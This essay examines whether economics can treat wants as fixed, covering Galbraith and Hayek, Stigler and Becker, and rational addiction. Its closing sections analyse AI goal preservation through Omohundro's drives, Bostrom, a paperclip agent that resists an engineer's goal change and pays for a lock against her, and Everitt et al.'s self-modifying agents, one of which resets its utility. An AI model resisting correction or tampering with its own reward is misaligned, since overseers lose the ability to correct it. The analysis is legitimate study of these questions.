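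The abstraction therefore needs the condition that the process under study does not change the wants by which people judge its results. The coffee tax meets this condition over a month, but the advertising and the lessons do not. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary. Learning to read changes what children want, but if they would have welcomed it beforehand and are glad of it afterwards, the change doesn't affect how they judge the result.

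An economist who only wants to forecast does not need to assume that wants are fixed if she can find a rule for how they change. Knight doubted that such rules exist, but theorists have since built models that include them. In *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences*, for example, people's attitudes to risk depend on how much risk markets have exposed them to. "Endogenous" means that the model explains preferences instead of taking them as given. If the rule is right, the economist can forecast what people will want under each policy, but she still needs some other basis for judging which policy is better for them.

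This also limits Friedman's hope, in the 1953 essay, that better economics would bring people closer together on economic policy. He believed that disinterested citizens in the West disagree about policy mainly because they predict different results. He thought both sides of the minimum wage debate wanted everyone to earn a living wage but disagreed about whether the law would achieve this. But the members of the town council could agree on every prediction about violins and football and still disagree about whether to go by the wants of the eight-year-olds or the eighteen-year-olds.

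The economists Michael Albert and Robin Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Friedman's passage on wants and agree that the assumption should be judged by its results. They object to his division of labour because they think economists who want to compare the merits of whole economic systems must have a good deal to say about how preferences form. Their objection is strong for such comparisons, since people learn many of their wants within the economic system they grow up in, but it has little force against a forecast of next month's coffee sales.

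### Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that much of the production of rich countries creates the wants that it satisfies. He called this the dependence effect. People come to want what they see others enjoying, and producers also create wants deliberately through advertising and salesmanship. Galbraith concluded that such wants can't be urgent, since people would not have them if nobody had contrived them. He therefore thought that rich countries had little reason to produce ever more private goods and should spend more on the public services they were neglecting.

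The economist Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people learn most of their wants from the society around them, but denied that this makes those wants unimportant. He thought that the only innate wants were probably those for food, shelter and sex. If wants were unimportant because they were learned, he argued, all art would be unimportant too. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one, and Hayek had learned his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope from others. Schools deliberately teach children to like literature, and employ writers to help. Hayek saw nothing wrong with this, and did not think a pupil's taste for poetry was worthless just because she owed it to her teachers.

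This refutes Galbraith's inference. The origin of a want does not show how much it matters to the person who has it. But the example of schooling doesn't support taking wants as fixed, because schooling changes the wants by which people judge its results. Hayek can't show that the lessons were worthwhile by pointing out that the pupils now enjoy poetry, since one could equally defend a school that taught them to enjoy gambling. He relies on readers agreeing that literature is worth enjoying, which is a judgement about the want itself and would not follow from any given set of wants.

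Hayek also argued that producers influence what consumers want but do not determine it. He accused Galbraith of choosing words such as "dependent on" and "fruits of" to suggest that they do determine it, without saying so outright. Every producer tries to influence consumers, he wrote, but so do its rivals, and consumers also learn from each other. Producers' combined but uncoordinated efforts are only one element in the environment that shapes wants, and each consumer can still choose among all the offers. Hayek conceded that if a producer really could determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

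Competition of this kind protects consumers from any single firm, but it doesn't make their wants independent of production as a whole. Twenty car makers may fail to win each other's customers and still, between them, produce a public that can't imagine living without a car. Wants can't be taken as fixed if the process changes the relevant ones at all, even if nobody planned or controls the change.

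Galbraith and Hayek each claimed more than the dependence effect can support. If an economy helps to create the wants it satisfies, satisfying them is weaker evidence in its favour. But this isn't evidence that the goods have no value, and it doesn't show that people would gain more from public services, since they learn to want those too. McPherson observes that economists avoid this difficulty by supposing that wants are "given".

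### What the evidence shows about markets and wants

How much this matters in practice depends on how much economic life changes what people want. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles collected evidence from several social sciences. He started from the premise that economists cannot accurately predict or coherently evaluate the consequences of a policy or institution if they ignore its effect on preferences. He thought the evidence that markets affect preferences was substantial, but admitted that little of it would convince a confirmed sceptic.

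People may behave differently in a market without having different wants, so Bowles asks whether a change in behaviour carries over to other settings. In a laboratory study by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, a player proposed how to divide ten dollars with a partner. In one version, the partner could accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. In another, the partner had no say. Proposers offered less when the researchers described the game as an exchange and gave the role of proposer to people who had done well in a quiz. Bowles doesn't think this market-like setting made people more selfish by nature. It seems to have brought out motives they already had, and he knew of no evidence that such framing has a lasting effect.

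Jeffrey Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, later tested for a deeper effect. He found that greater anonymity and the market institution both reduced people's concern for others, and that competition encouraged them to act opportunistically. This supports Bowles's view, although an experiment on this scale can't show the effects of a lifetime of buying and selling.

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer came closer to testing whether the effect carries over. In their experiment, five players decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Under the standard rules, each player did best by keeping everything, whatever the others did. Other groups played under special rules that assigned the payoffs at random, which made it in each player's interest to contribute the maximum. After eight rounds, all the groups played seven more under the standard rules. Among the groups that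 could talk before each round, those who had played under the special rules gave significantly less than the others and reported that fairness had guided them less. The effect outlasted the special rules, though only by the length of a session. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concluded that players whose self-interest had led them to contribute got no practice in thinking about fairness.

Payments for good deeds test fixed wants more directly. If people's wants stay the same, offering money for something they already do willingly should lead them to do at least as much of it. In 1974 William Upton studied 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, and offered money to some of them. Among people whose past donations showed strong motivation, those offered money were substantially less likely to give blood. Among the less motivated, the offer seemed to make giving slightly more likely,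 but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In Switzerland, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that offering compensation made citizens less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near them.

These results count against the simplest forecast, but they don't prove that anyone's preferences changed. The Swiss may have taken the offer as new information that the site was dangerous. The blood donors may have valued giving, and a paid donation is less of a gift. Later evidence is mixed. The economist Rajiv Sethi, in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, notes that small cash payments raised vaccination rates in Sweden, while a randomised trial in the United States found that payments had negative effects on people hesitant about the vaccine. Researchers disagree about whether Ohio's million-dollar lottery for vaccinated residents raised vaccination at all. Friedman could fairly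 reply that his critics have found cases where the usual prediction fails but have not yet supplied a theory that predicts better across the whole range of cases.

The evidence about advertising favours Hayek more than Galbraith. Bowles cites studies of food brands, soap brands and films in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch. This fits Hayek's claim that other consumers influence us more than any one producer does. But these studies concern the choice between brands, while Galbraith's complaint was about how much people want in total.

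Studies of work probably provide the best evidence of lasting change. Over three decades, the sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues studied how much freedom people had to direct their own work. In surveys of employed men in the United States, Japan and Poland, those with more of this freedom valued self-direction more in other parts of life, including in how they brought up their children. Independent people might choose independent jobs, so Kohn's group also followed people over time and estimated the influence in each direction. They found influence in both directions, including an effect of the job on the person. Robert Karasek used data on Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, while those whose jobs became more active became more active in both.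 He found this pattern in eight of the nine groups he examined.

Job redesign is close to a natural experiment because the employers made the changes, and leisure and politics lie well outside the workplace. The workers may still have wanted the same things as before and only gained or lost the confidence to pursue them. Even so, an economist who judged a new job design only by wages and output would miss some of its effects on people's lives.

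Evidence on schools is thinner. Researchers have known for decades that people with more schooling earn more, and that only a modest part of the difference comes from the skills measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Bowles and Herbert Gintis suggest that schools also make pupils more patient, less averse to effort and more cooperative with authority. Two parallel studies from the 1970s fit this idea. Teachers gave better grades to pupils whose classmates described them as dependable and punctual, and supervisors gave better ratings to employees whose workmates described them the same way. Supervisors gave lower ratings to employees described as creative or independent, and teachers did much the same with pupils' grades. But rewarding a trait doesn't necessarily produce it, and Bowles says these studies are too slight to generalise from.

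The condition looks least safe for whole economies, which are also the hardest case to study. The anthropologist Paul Bohannan described how the Tiv of Nigeria separated exchangeable goods into classes, such as everyday domestic goods and prestige goods. Only exchanges within a class were morally neutral. As markets spread, money put a price on everything and eroded these divisions. An economist who judged the extra trade by the wants of people who had grown up with money could count it as a gain, but much of it was improper by the older standard.

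Bowles grants that there are good reasons to treat preferences as fixed. The assumption gives economists a common framework and stops them from explaining away every failed forecast as a change in taste. It also reflects a healthy suspicion of governments that want to improve people's characters. He says realism is not one of its merits, which Friedman would readily have conceded. Friedman can't so easily dismiss the objection that the assumption sometimes gives poor predictions, and that where a policy changes wants, economists can't judge from even a good prediction whether the policy succeeded.

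An economist who disliked this conclusion could deny that the underlying wants had changed in any of these cases. George Stigler and Gary Becker did this in 1977, and made much stronger claims about fixed tastes than Friedman had.

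## Explaining changed behaviour with unchanging tastes

Friedman had treated wants as fixed only as a working abstraction, but Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". Their title is the old saying that there is no disputing about tastes. They took it to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, give people nothing to argue about, because they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The more usual reading is that argument has to stop once a disagreement turns out to be one of taste.

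Stigler and Becker thought it was too easy to explain behaviour by a change in tastes. If coffee sales fall, an economist can say that people like coffee less, and if sales rise, she can say that they like it more. Stigler and Becker wanted her to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, and they counted as prices such things as the time and skill it takes to enjoy something. They admitted that nobody could prove their hypothesis, since it is a claim about the world and not about logic, and that many facts still did not fit it. Like Friedman, they asked readers to judge it by its results. They chose four kinds of behaviour that seem to show tastes changing (addiction, habit, responses to advertising, and fashion) and tried to explain each one with a fixed utility function.

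### Learning to like music

Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker's explanation depends on separating what people buy from what they want. A concert ticket is no use in itself. The listener combines it with an evening and with whatever she knows about music, and produces something she enjoys, which they call music appreciation. Her utility depends on the amount of appreciation, not on the hours of listening:

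U = U(M, Z)

M = M(t, S)

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

Here M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she enjoys. She produces appreciation from listening time t and a stock of musical skill S, and an hour of listening produces more if she has more skill. Her skill in period j depends on how much appreciation she produced in earlier periods and on her education, E. Only t and S change over time, while the function U stays the same.

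Nobody sells appreciation in a shop, but it has a cost, which economists call a shadow price:

πⱼ = w/MPⱼ − Aⱼ

In this formula, w is the value of an hour of her time and MPⱼ is the extra appreciation that one more hour would produce, so the first term is the cost of the time needed for one more unit. The second term, Aⱼ, lowers the price by the present value of the time she will save later because listening now builds her skill. As her skill grows, each hour produces more and the price of appreciation tends to fall, so she consumes more of it, as she would of anything that had become cheaper.

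In an invented two-year example, Nadia has ten free hours a week. Her utility in each year is √M + √Z, where M is her appreciation of music and Z is the number of hours she spends on other things. Her appreciation is her skill multiplied by her hours of listening. Her skill starts at 0.25. If she produces at least one unit of appreciation a week in the first year, her skill rises to 1.5 in the second. Otherwise it stays at 0.25.

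If she ignored the second year, she would listen for two hours a week, which gives a utility of √0.5 + √8, or about 3.54. Four hours gives √1 + √6, or about 3.45, so listening more slightly lowers her utility in the first year. But four hours is just enough to raise her skill. Her best choice is then six hours, which gives a utility of √9 + √4 = 5.

| | Skill | Hours of music | Appreciation | Other hours | Utility |
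|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3.45 |
| Second year | 1.5 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5.00 |

Her total over the two years is 8.45, compared with 7.07 had she listened for two hours throughout. In the model, a unit of appreciation now takes her forty minutes instead of four hours, but a friend who saw her listening rise from four hours to six would probably say that she had acquired a taste for music.

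She listens for longer only because she wants much more appreciation once each unit takes less time. If she had wanted only one unit a week, she would have cut her listening to forty minutes, and the same friend would have said that she had gone off music. Stigler and Becker therefore expect listening time to grow with experience when demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that people want much more of it when each unit takes less time to produce. They also expect this growth to weaken in old age, when fewer years remain to use any new skill.

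Nobody can observe skill or appreciation directly, and this weakens the explanation. Nadia's utility from music is √(S × t), which equals √S × √t, so skill works exactly like a weight on her hours of listening. That weight, √S, rises from 0.5 to about 1.22. An economist who sees only the hours could equally well say that her taste for listening has more than doubled. Unlike a bare change of taste, though, Stigler and Becker's account includes a rule for how the weight grows and assumes that Nadia foresees this growth, which is why she listens for four hours in the first year instead of two. Their account also supports the objection to Callard's view of the music student, because in it the student always wanted appreciation but was bad at producing it.

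### Heroin, habits, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by assuming that past euphoria reduces, rather than increases, the user's capacity to produce more of it. Suppose one dose gives him one unit of euphoria at first and half a unit later. If he insists on a full unit, he will take two doses, so his use grows although his tastes have not changed. If he cared less about getting the full unit, he would cut down as euphoria became more expensive. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes the growth in heroin use, whereas most people suppose that the addiction causes the insensitivity.

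A testable implication of the theory is that taxing a harmfully addictive good, or jailing those who deal in it, should mostly take money from addicts, while the same measures applied to a beneficially addictive good should mostly reduce consumption. But the theory doesn't explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation. This is a large gap because they hold that tastes are much the same in everyone.

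Their treatment of habit is more convincing because its quantities are easier to measure. A shopper who always uses the same supplier may be saving herself the effort of searching. Suppose a search for a good price costs C, the good costs p, and the price she found gets worse by a fraction d with each purchase. She spends least by searching again after roughly √(2C/(d × p)) purchases. If a search costs £2 worth of her time, the good costs £4, and the price worsens by 1 per cent each time, she should search once every ten purchases. Between searches, she will appear to be buying out of habit. The same reasoning explains why the young often adapt to a new way of life faster than the old, who have more invested in the existing one and fewer years to recover the cost of changing.

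Advertising is the hardest case, since Galbraith had said that its purpose is to create desires. Stigler and Becker reply that it changes what people believe a product will do for them. Suppose coffee drinkers want to feel sophisticated, and a campaign persuades them that each £3 cup provides 50% more of that feeling than they had thought. They now believe that £2 of coffee provides as much sophistication as they used to expect from £3, so they buy more. This explanation works whether or not the campaign's claim is true, but it suggests a test. If the campaign changed only beliefs, drinkers who learned that the claim was false should return to their old habits, whereas drinkers who had acquired a love of coffee would keep buying more.

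Stigler and Becker explain fashion in a similar way. People want social distinction, and a person's distinction is the sum of what her surroundings give her and what she adds by spending. When her neighbours buy new clothes, her surroundings give her less distinction, so she has to spend more to keep the same total. Stigler and Becker infer that a rise in everyone's income should increase spending on fashion more than a rise in one person's income would, so rich countries should care more about fashion than poor ones even if their tastes are identical. They call these comments tentative and concede that the idea sounds somewhat circular, since people seem to choose new things because they are new. They reply that runners on a track don't run to get anywhere either. But an economist's explanation rules out less as she counts more kinds of purchase as attempts to gain distinction.

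### Rational addiction

Becker returned to addiction with Kevin Murphy, a colleague at Chicago. In Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, "rational" means that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, set out a version of the model in separate time periods. The addict chooses his consumption so as to maximise

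U(c₀, q₀, A₀) + β·U(c₁, q₁, A₁) + β²·U(c₂, q₂, A₂) + …

where c is cigarettes, q is other goods, and β is a number below one that gives later periods less weight. The remaining term, A, is a stock of past consumption:

Aₜ = cₜ₋₁ + (1 − δ)·Aₜ₋₁

Each period the smoker adds the last period's cigarettes to the stock, and a fraction δ of the old stock fades away. If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes him worse off, but it also makes the next cigarette worth more to him, which economists call reinforcement. The smoker allows for both effects when he plans how much to smoke. Since β is constant, he sticks to his plan unless he learns something new, so his self-control never fails.

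Becker and Murphy's most interesting results come from strong reinforcement. The smoker may then have a level of smoking that he could keep up indefinitely but that is unstable, so small disturbances can have large effects. Suppose that level is eight cigarettes a day. If he smokes nine, his stock grows, which makes him want more, and he climbs to twenty. If he smokes seven, his stock shrinks and he drifts down to none. The model also implies that people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey" rather than gradually, and that addicts often go on binges. These patterns follow from a fixed utility function, even though observers usually cite them as evidence that addicts are not choosing rationally at all.

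The 1988 model explains growing use differently from the 1977 account of heroin. In the earlier account, the user takes more because each dose does less for him, while in the 1988 model he takes more because past doses make the next one more valuable. Both assume a fixed utility function and allow use to grow, so an economist can't infer from the growth alone which function, if either, the addict has.

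### Cigarettes and milk

A smoker who plans ahead should smoke less now if he expects cigarettes to become much more expensive next year, because a stronger addiction would then cost him more. A smoker who merely responds to his existing habit would not cut back until the price rose. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) used this difference to test the model in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*. They examined whether lower past and future prices raise current consumption, and found that the evidence tended to support both effects.

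They also estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in consumption that follows a 1 per cent change in price, and found that it was almost twice as large in the long run as in the short run. If a permanent 10 per cent price rise cut smoking by 4 per cent at first, for example, it would eventually cut it by nearly 8 per cent, because smoking less each year weakens the habit the following year. A government that raises cigarette tax should therefore expect considerably less extra revenue in the long run than in the first years.

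The effect of past prices shows only that smoking is habitual. The effect of future prices suggests that smokers look ahead, but it doesn't show that their tastes are fixed. A smoker who knows that smoking will change his tastes, and doesn't want it to, also has a reason to cut down before a price rise.

Even the evidence for looking ahead proved doubtful. Economists who test the model usually estimate an equation of this form:

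cₜ = a₀ + a₁·cₜ₋₁ + a₂·pₜ + a₃·cₜ₊₁

Here p is the price, and next year's consumption stands in for the smoker's expectations. A positive a₁ counts as evidence of reinforcement and a positive a₃ as evidence of foresight. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), Auld and Grootendorst applied the method to goods that nobody considers addictive, and found that milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive. Dragone and Raggi point out that milk even appeared more addictive than cigarettes in the Canadian data used in the study.

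A slow change in habits can look like rational addiction. Suppose people drink 100 litres of milk each in one year, 98 the next and 96 the year after, because breakfast habits are slowly changing. The middle figure is half the first plus half the last. An equation that explains each year's consumption by that of the years before and after will therefore give both a positive coefficient, although no milk drinker has planned anything. Auld and Grootendorst simulated data to find out when such false results occur. High serial correlation, which means that each year's consumption closely resembles the last, was enough to make them likely. Even a small amount of feedback from consumption to prices had the same effect, as did some common statistical techniques. They concluded that records of total consumption over time are often insufficient to distinguish rational addiction from simple persistence.

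Their result discredits the method economists were using to test the theory. If milk passes a test for addiction, it means little that cigarettes pass it too. The theory may still be right that smokers look ahead.

Dragone and Raggi tried to fix the test by replacing next year's consumption in the equation with next year's price. In simulations, the new equation did not misclassify consumers who were persistent but had no foresight as rational addicts. When they applied it to the Canadian data on milk, eggs, oranges and cigarettes, all four goods showed persistence, with coefficients on last year's consumption between 0.75 and 0.88. Next year's price had a statistically significant effect only for cigarettes, with a coefficient of −0.14 and a standard error of 0.015. Their estimate of the long-run elasticity for cigarettes, −0.59, was again much larger than the short-run estimate, −0.23.

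This restores some of the evidence for foresight in smoking, though the records are annual and begin only in the 1960s, so there are few observations. The milk estimate was also imprecise (0.285, with a standard error of 0.169), so the test didn't find foresight among milk drinkers but couldn't rule it out. Foresight wouldn't make milk addictive in any case, since people who aren't addicted to soup still buy extra tins before a price rise.

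### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

All these models put restrictions on the utility function. Nadia cares about appreciation and other activities, and her past matters only through her skill. Without such restrictions, anyone can find a fixed utility function for any behaviour whatever. Take any policy, that is, any rule that picks one action in each situation, and let a history be a complete record of everything that happens. The proof needs two lines:

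1. Let u(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the policy picks, and 0 otherwise.
2. An agent who follows the policy is certain to get 1, and no history scores more than 1, so the policy maximises expected utility.

Even the agent in the money pump can be described as maximising a utility function. The function gives 1 to the history in which she makes every swap and pays for each one, and a lower value to every other history.

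Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in a 2018 post about coherence arguments. According to these arguments, of which the money pump is one, an agent will accept needless losses unless its choices fit some utility function. They don't show by themselves that a highly intelligent AI system must pursue goals, although some people had drawn that conclusion. Shah pointed out that a robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function, one that ranks histories full of twitching above all others. Nobody can exploit the robot, and it has no goals in any ordinary sense. To conclude that a system will be goal-directed, one must also assume something about what it cares about, for example that it values money or the state of the world and not the exact order of its own movements.

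The same construction shows why a function over whole histories predicts nothing by itself. Suppose an observer has recorded ten of Nadia's lunches. One function gives 1 to the history with those ten lunches followed by stew, and another gives 1 to the history with the same ten followed by lentils. Both fit the record, but they predict different lunches for next Friday. Recording more lunches won't help, because the observer can always write two such functions for the lunch after that. The observer can identify the right one only if she already knows what Nadia will do.

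Stigler and Becker called their own hypothesis "trivial", but only in the milder sense that it tells economists to apply their standard logic as widely as possible. They require every change in behaviour to come from a change in prices or incomes, and they hold that people buy less of a commodity when its price rises. A function over whole histories need not meet either condition. The fixed function in Nadia's music example is useful because one short formula covers both years, and someone who knew the formula and the rule for skill could have predicted the second year's listening.

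This protection depends on how strict the restrictions are, though. An economist who can invent a new commodity or kind of skill whenever a forecast fails has almost as much freedom as one who can say that tastes have changed. Stigler and Becker thought that appeals to changing tastes were a way to disguise failures of analysis, but appeals to unobservable "euphoric capital" could disguise them too.

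### Describing, predicting and judging

A fixed utility function can always describe what someone did. Whether it predicts what she will do next depends on the restrictions placed on it, which have to be justified separately for each good, as they may have been for cigarettes. Even good predictions don't show whether the function identifies which of her evaluations should count.

Two models of smoking can make the same forecasts but support different taxes. In the rational addiction model, smokers have already weighed the damage to themselves, so a government should tax cigarettes only to correct for the costs that fall on others. Gruber and Koszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, argue that the evidence fits at least as well with a model in which smokers are more impatient about the choice between now and the next period than about choices between later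 periods. Such a smoker plans in January to quit in March, but in March he would rather put it off. A tax that made him quit might be good for him by his own January standard. Dragone and Raggi note that the solutions for consistent and inconsistent smokers have the same form, so no sharp test can tell them apart.

Stigler and Becker used their model to judge choices as well as predict them. They wrote that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the harm would have higher utility than if someone had prevented him from using the drug. This must be true in their model, because he chose the option that his utility function ranked highest. But higher utility means he is better off only if that function measures how well his life goes, and we can't tell that from his purchases.

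The US Food and Drug Administration used this kind of reasoning when it assessed graphic warning labels for cigarette packets. It severely discounted the benefits of reduced smoking because people who stop lose the pleasure of it. It measured that pleasure as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. A smoker who would pay £15 for a £10 packet counts as losing £5 when she goes without. Song, Brown and Glantz (2014), in *When Health Policy and Empirical Evidence Collide*, object that this measure rests on rational choice theory, which they challenge with evidence from psychology and behavioural economics. The calculation also relies on the preferences people had as smokers, even after they have quit. A woman who stopped five years ago and is glad she did might not consider the missing cigarettes a loss.

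Knight thought that people could dispute only about value judgements, so he would hardly have ended the discussion at the utility function. Ross Emmett's *De gustibus est disputandum* replies to Stigler and Becker in imitation of Knight's style, and its title reverses theirs to mean that tastes are open to dispute.

Whether Nadia seems to gain from her second year of music can depend on how her behaviour is described. In the skill model she gains, because her utility rises from 3.45 to 5. An economist could instead record the same hours as a change of taste, in which the weight on listening rises from 0.5 to 1.22. The second year is still worth 5 by the new weight, but by the old weight its six hours of music and four of other things are worth only about 3.22, less than the 3.54 she could have had by listening for two hours and leaving her tastes unchanged. Because the hours are the same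 in both descriptions, the economist can't tell from them whether the old weight was a measure of Nadia's skill or a standard by which to judge her later life.

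## The argument that a capable AI would protect its goals from change

An agent deciding whether to let its goals change can judge the change only by its present goals, whereas an economist looking back on Nadia's two years of music can score them by her old weight on listening or by her new one. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this point to argue in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification.

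Omohundro gave the reasoning in a short talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). When a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does from then on. Faster algorithms would help it serve its goals better, but if it changed the goals themselves by mistake, it might serve the old ones badly. It therefore has reason to examine any change carefully, to work out exactly what its goals are, and to protect them. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. This is worse by the agent's original standard than an ordinary failure, because the agent now works against its earlier goals.

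The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He restricts it to final goals, since any intelligent agent will often drop one instrumental goal for another as it learns. Goal preservation, which means acting to prevent changes to one's own final goals, is itself instrumental, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals in the future if it still has them then. This reasoning applies only to goals that concern the future. Bostrom thinks that for software, goal preservation is in a sense more basic than survival, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops, as long as another keeps the same goals. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", a word Bostrom disliked because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people with very different goals have reason to fill in a tax return, though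 none of them has a drive to do it.

The argument would be much less worrying if intelligence brought good goals with it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning. He allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a system could plan very well and still lack the ability to understand them. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it is little help in predicting the goals of the systems people actually build.

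### Paperclips and staples

Suppose an agent runs a factory with a year's supply of wire, and its utility is the number of paperclips it brings about by the end of the year. Without interference, it will make 1,000,000 paperclips. An engineer proposes to replace its utility function with one that counts staples, after which it would make 1,200,000 staples and no paperclips. The agent's present function assigns that future a utility of 0, so the agent refuses. The new function would assign it 1,200,000, but the agent decides using the function it has now.

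If there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineer will make the change without asking, the expected number of paperclips falls to 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. The agent would give up the wire for up to 100,000 paperclips in exchange for a lock certain to keep her out. If the chance were 1 per cent, it would give up the wire for at most 10,000. How hard the agent resists depends on how likely the change is and how many paperclips it would lose by resisting.

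The agent would also give up its goal in exchange for enough extra paperclips. If the engineer offered to have another factory make 1,500,000 more in return for the change, and the agent believed her, it would agree, because it protects its goal only as a means to getting paperclips. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes similar bargains. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than lose everything. If the paperclip agent would otherwise be scrapped, it would accept a utility function that valued paperclips and staples equally and led it to make 400,000 paperclips. Without that threat, it would refuse the same function, just as Omohundro's chess robot resists an engineer who wants it to play checkers too, because it would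 then play less chess.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

The paperclip agent foresees what a change of goals will do, and it judges the result by the goals it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when an agent lacks either feature. In their model, the agent's action at step t has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step:

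aₜ = (moveₜ, uₜ₊₁)

The agent leaves its goals alone by choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. The environment answers each action with an observation, and a utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. Each step into the future reduces the weight of a score by a factor γ. If hₜ is the history up to and including step t, the agents maximise the expected value of these sums:

Hedonistic agent: uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ·uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …

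Ignorant and realistic agents: uₜ(hₜ) + γ·uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …

The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have chosen by then, while the ignorant and realistic agents use their present utility function throughout. The ignorant agent expects its present policy to keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself, whereas the realistic agent expects the modified policy to choose them.

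Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that submits its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it submit a command resetting its utility function to 1 for everything. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and suppose that, by the original function, good chess earns 0.6 a step and an agent that no longer cares about chess earns 0.1. A steady score s is worth s/(1 − 0.9), or 10s, in total, so carrying on with good chess is worth 6. Suppose also that the program can reset its function and still make a good move in the same turn.

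| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of resetting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Resets |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent's 1.5 consists of 0.6 for the current move and 0.9 for all the careless moves after it. The hedonistic agent gets a perfect score by changing how it is scored, just as the town council would have had the eighteen-year-olds' approval whichever activity it had paid for. Everitt and colleagues write that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its score, and people could have trouble stopping it. The ignorant agent is more likely to harm itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

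For the realistic agent, they prove that if it starts with the best policy as judged by its first utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by that function. It may still rewrite itself, for instance to calculate faster, but only in ways that do no harm by that function. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent won't modify its utility function if it changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The newer theorem drops that condition, so it also covers an agent that breaks ties in any other way.

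Everitt and colleagues admit that a realistic agent performs well almost by definition, since they define it as one that maximises its original function with correct foresight. The other two agents are more informative because they show that a system can be very good at maximising and still discard its goals, if its designers built it to maximise the wrong quantity, whereas Omohundro expected almost any sufficiently powerful system to guard its goals. Everitt and colleagues associate the hedonistic design with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

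The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what every self-modification would do, that it can make any of them at any time without giving anything up, and that nobody else can modify it. Neither the agent's utility nor what it expects to observe depends on which modifications it has made. In this model, therefore, the agent doesn't care what goals it has, and nobody reacts to them.

### When present goals favour a change

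The exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom had already listed mostly arise where those assumptions fail. Bostrom gives four, the first being that an agent may change its goals to show others that it will keep its promises. It may also change them because others care what its goals are and it wants to please or thwart them. It may have a final goal about its own goals, or part of its utility function may take up more storage than it is worth. Omohundro also mentions storage, and adds the odd case of a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for the time its stored function equals zero.

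His remaining exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is a form of precommitment. Suppose a rival is thinking of stealing wire from the paperclip factory. The theft would leave the agent with 700,000 paperclips, and punishing the thief would cost it another 100,000. The agent would therefore let the thief go, and a rival who knows this will steal. But the agent could add a strong taste for retribution to its utility function and let the rival inspect it. If this deters the rival with probability p, the expected number of paperclips is

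1,000,000p + 600,000(1 − p)

which exceeds 700,000 whenever p is greater than one quarter. The change has a further cost if the agent keeps its taste for retribution after the danger has passed and goes on to spend wire on feuds. A far-sighted agent would include that in the calculation.

Omohundro calls the situations in which systems will want to change their utility functions rare and artificial. That description fits the self-referring function, but it fits signalling and bargaining less well, since both are routine among agents that deal with each other repeatedly. People may pay for an AI system, inspect it or switch it off, and some of them will care what its goals are. An agent dealing with these people could judge every proposed change strictly by its present goals and still end up with different ones.

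### An agent that wants better goals

Knight's person wants better wants more than she wants to satisfy the ones she has, so she comes under Bostrom's exception for final goals about one's own goals. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent motivated by certain values, such as compassion. It would accept a change that made it compassionate and resist one that made it cruel. He suggests a similar explanation for people who decide to have a child although they don't particularly like children. They expect to love the child for its own sake, and may place a final value on becoming someone who loves in that way. Or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and accept the change in their goals as part of becoming one.

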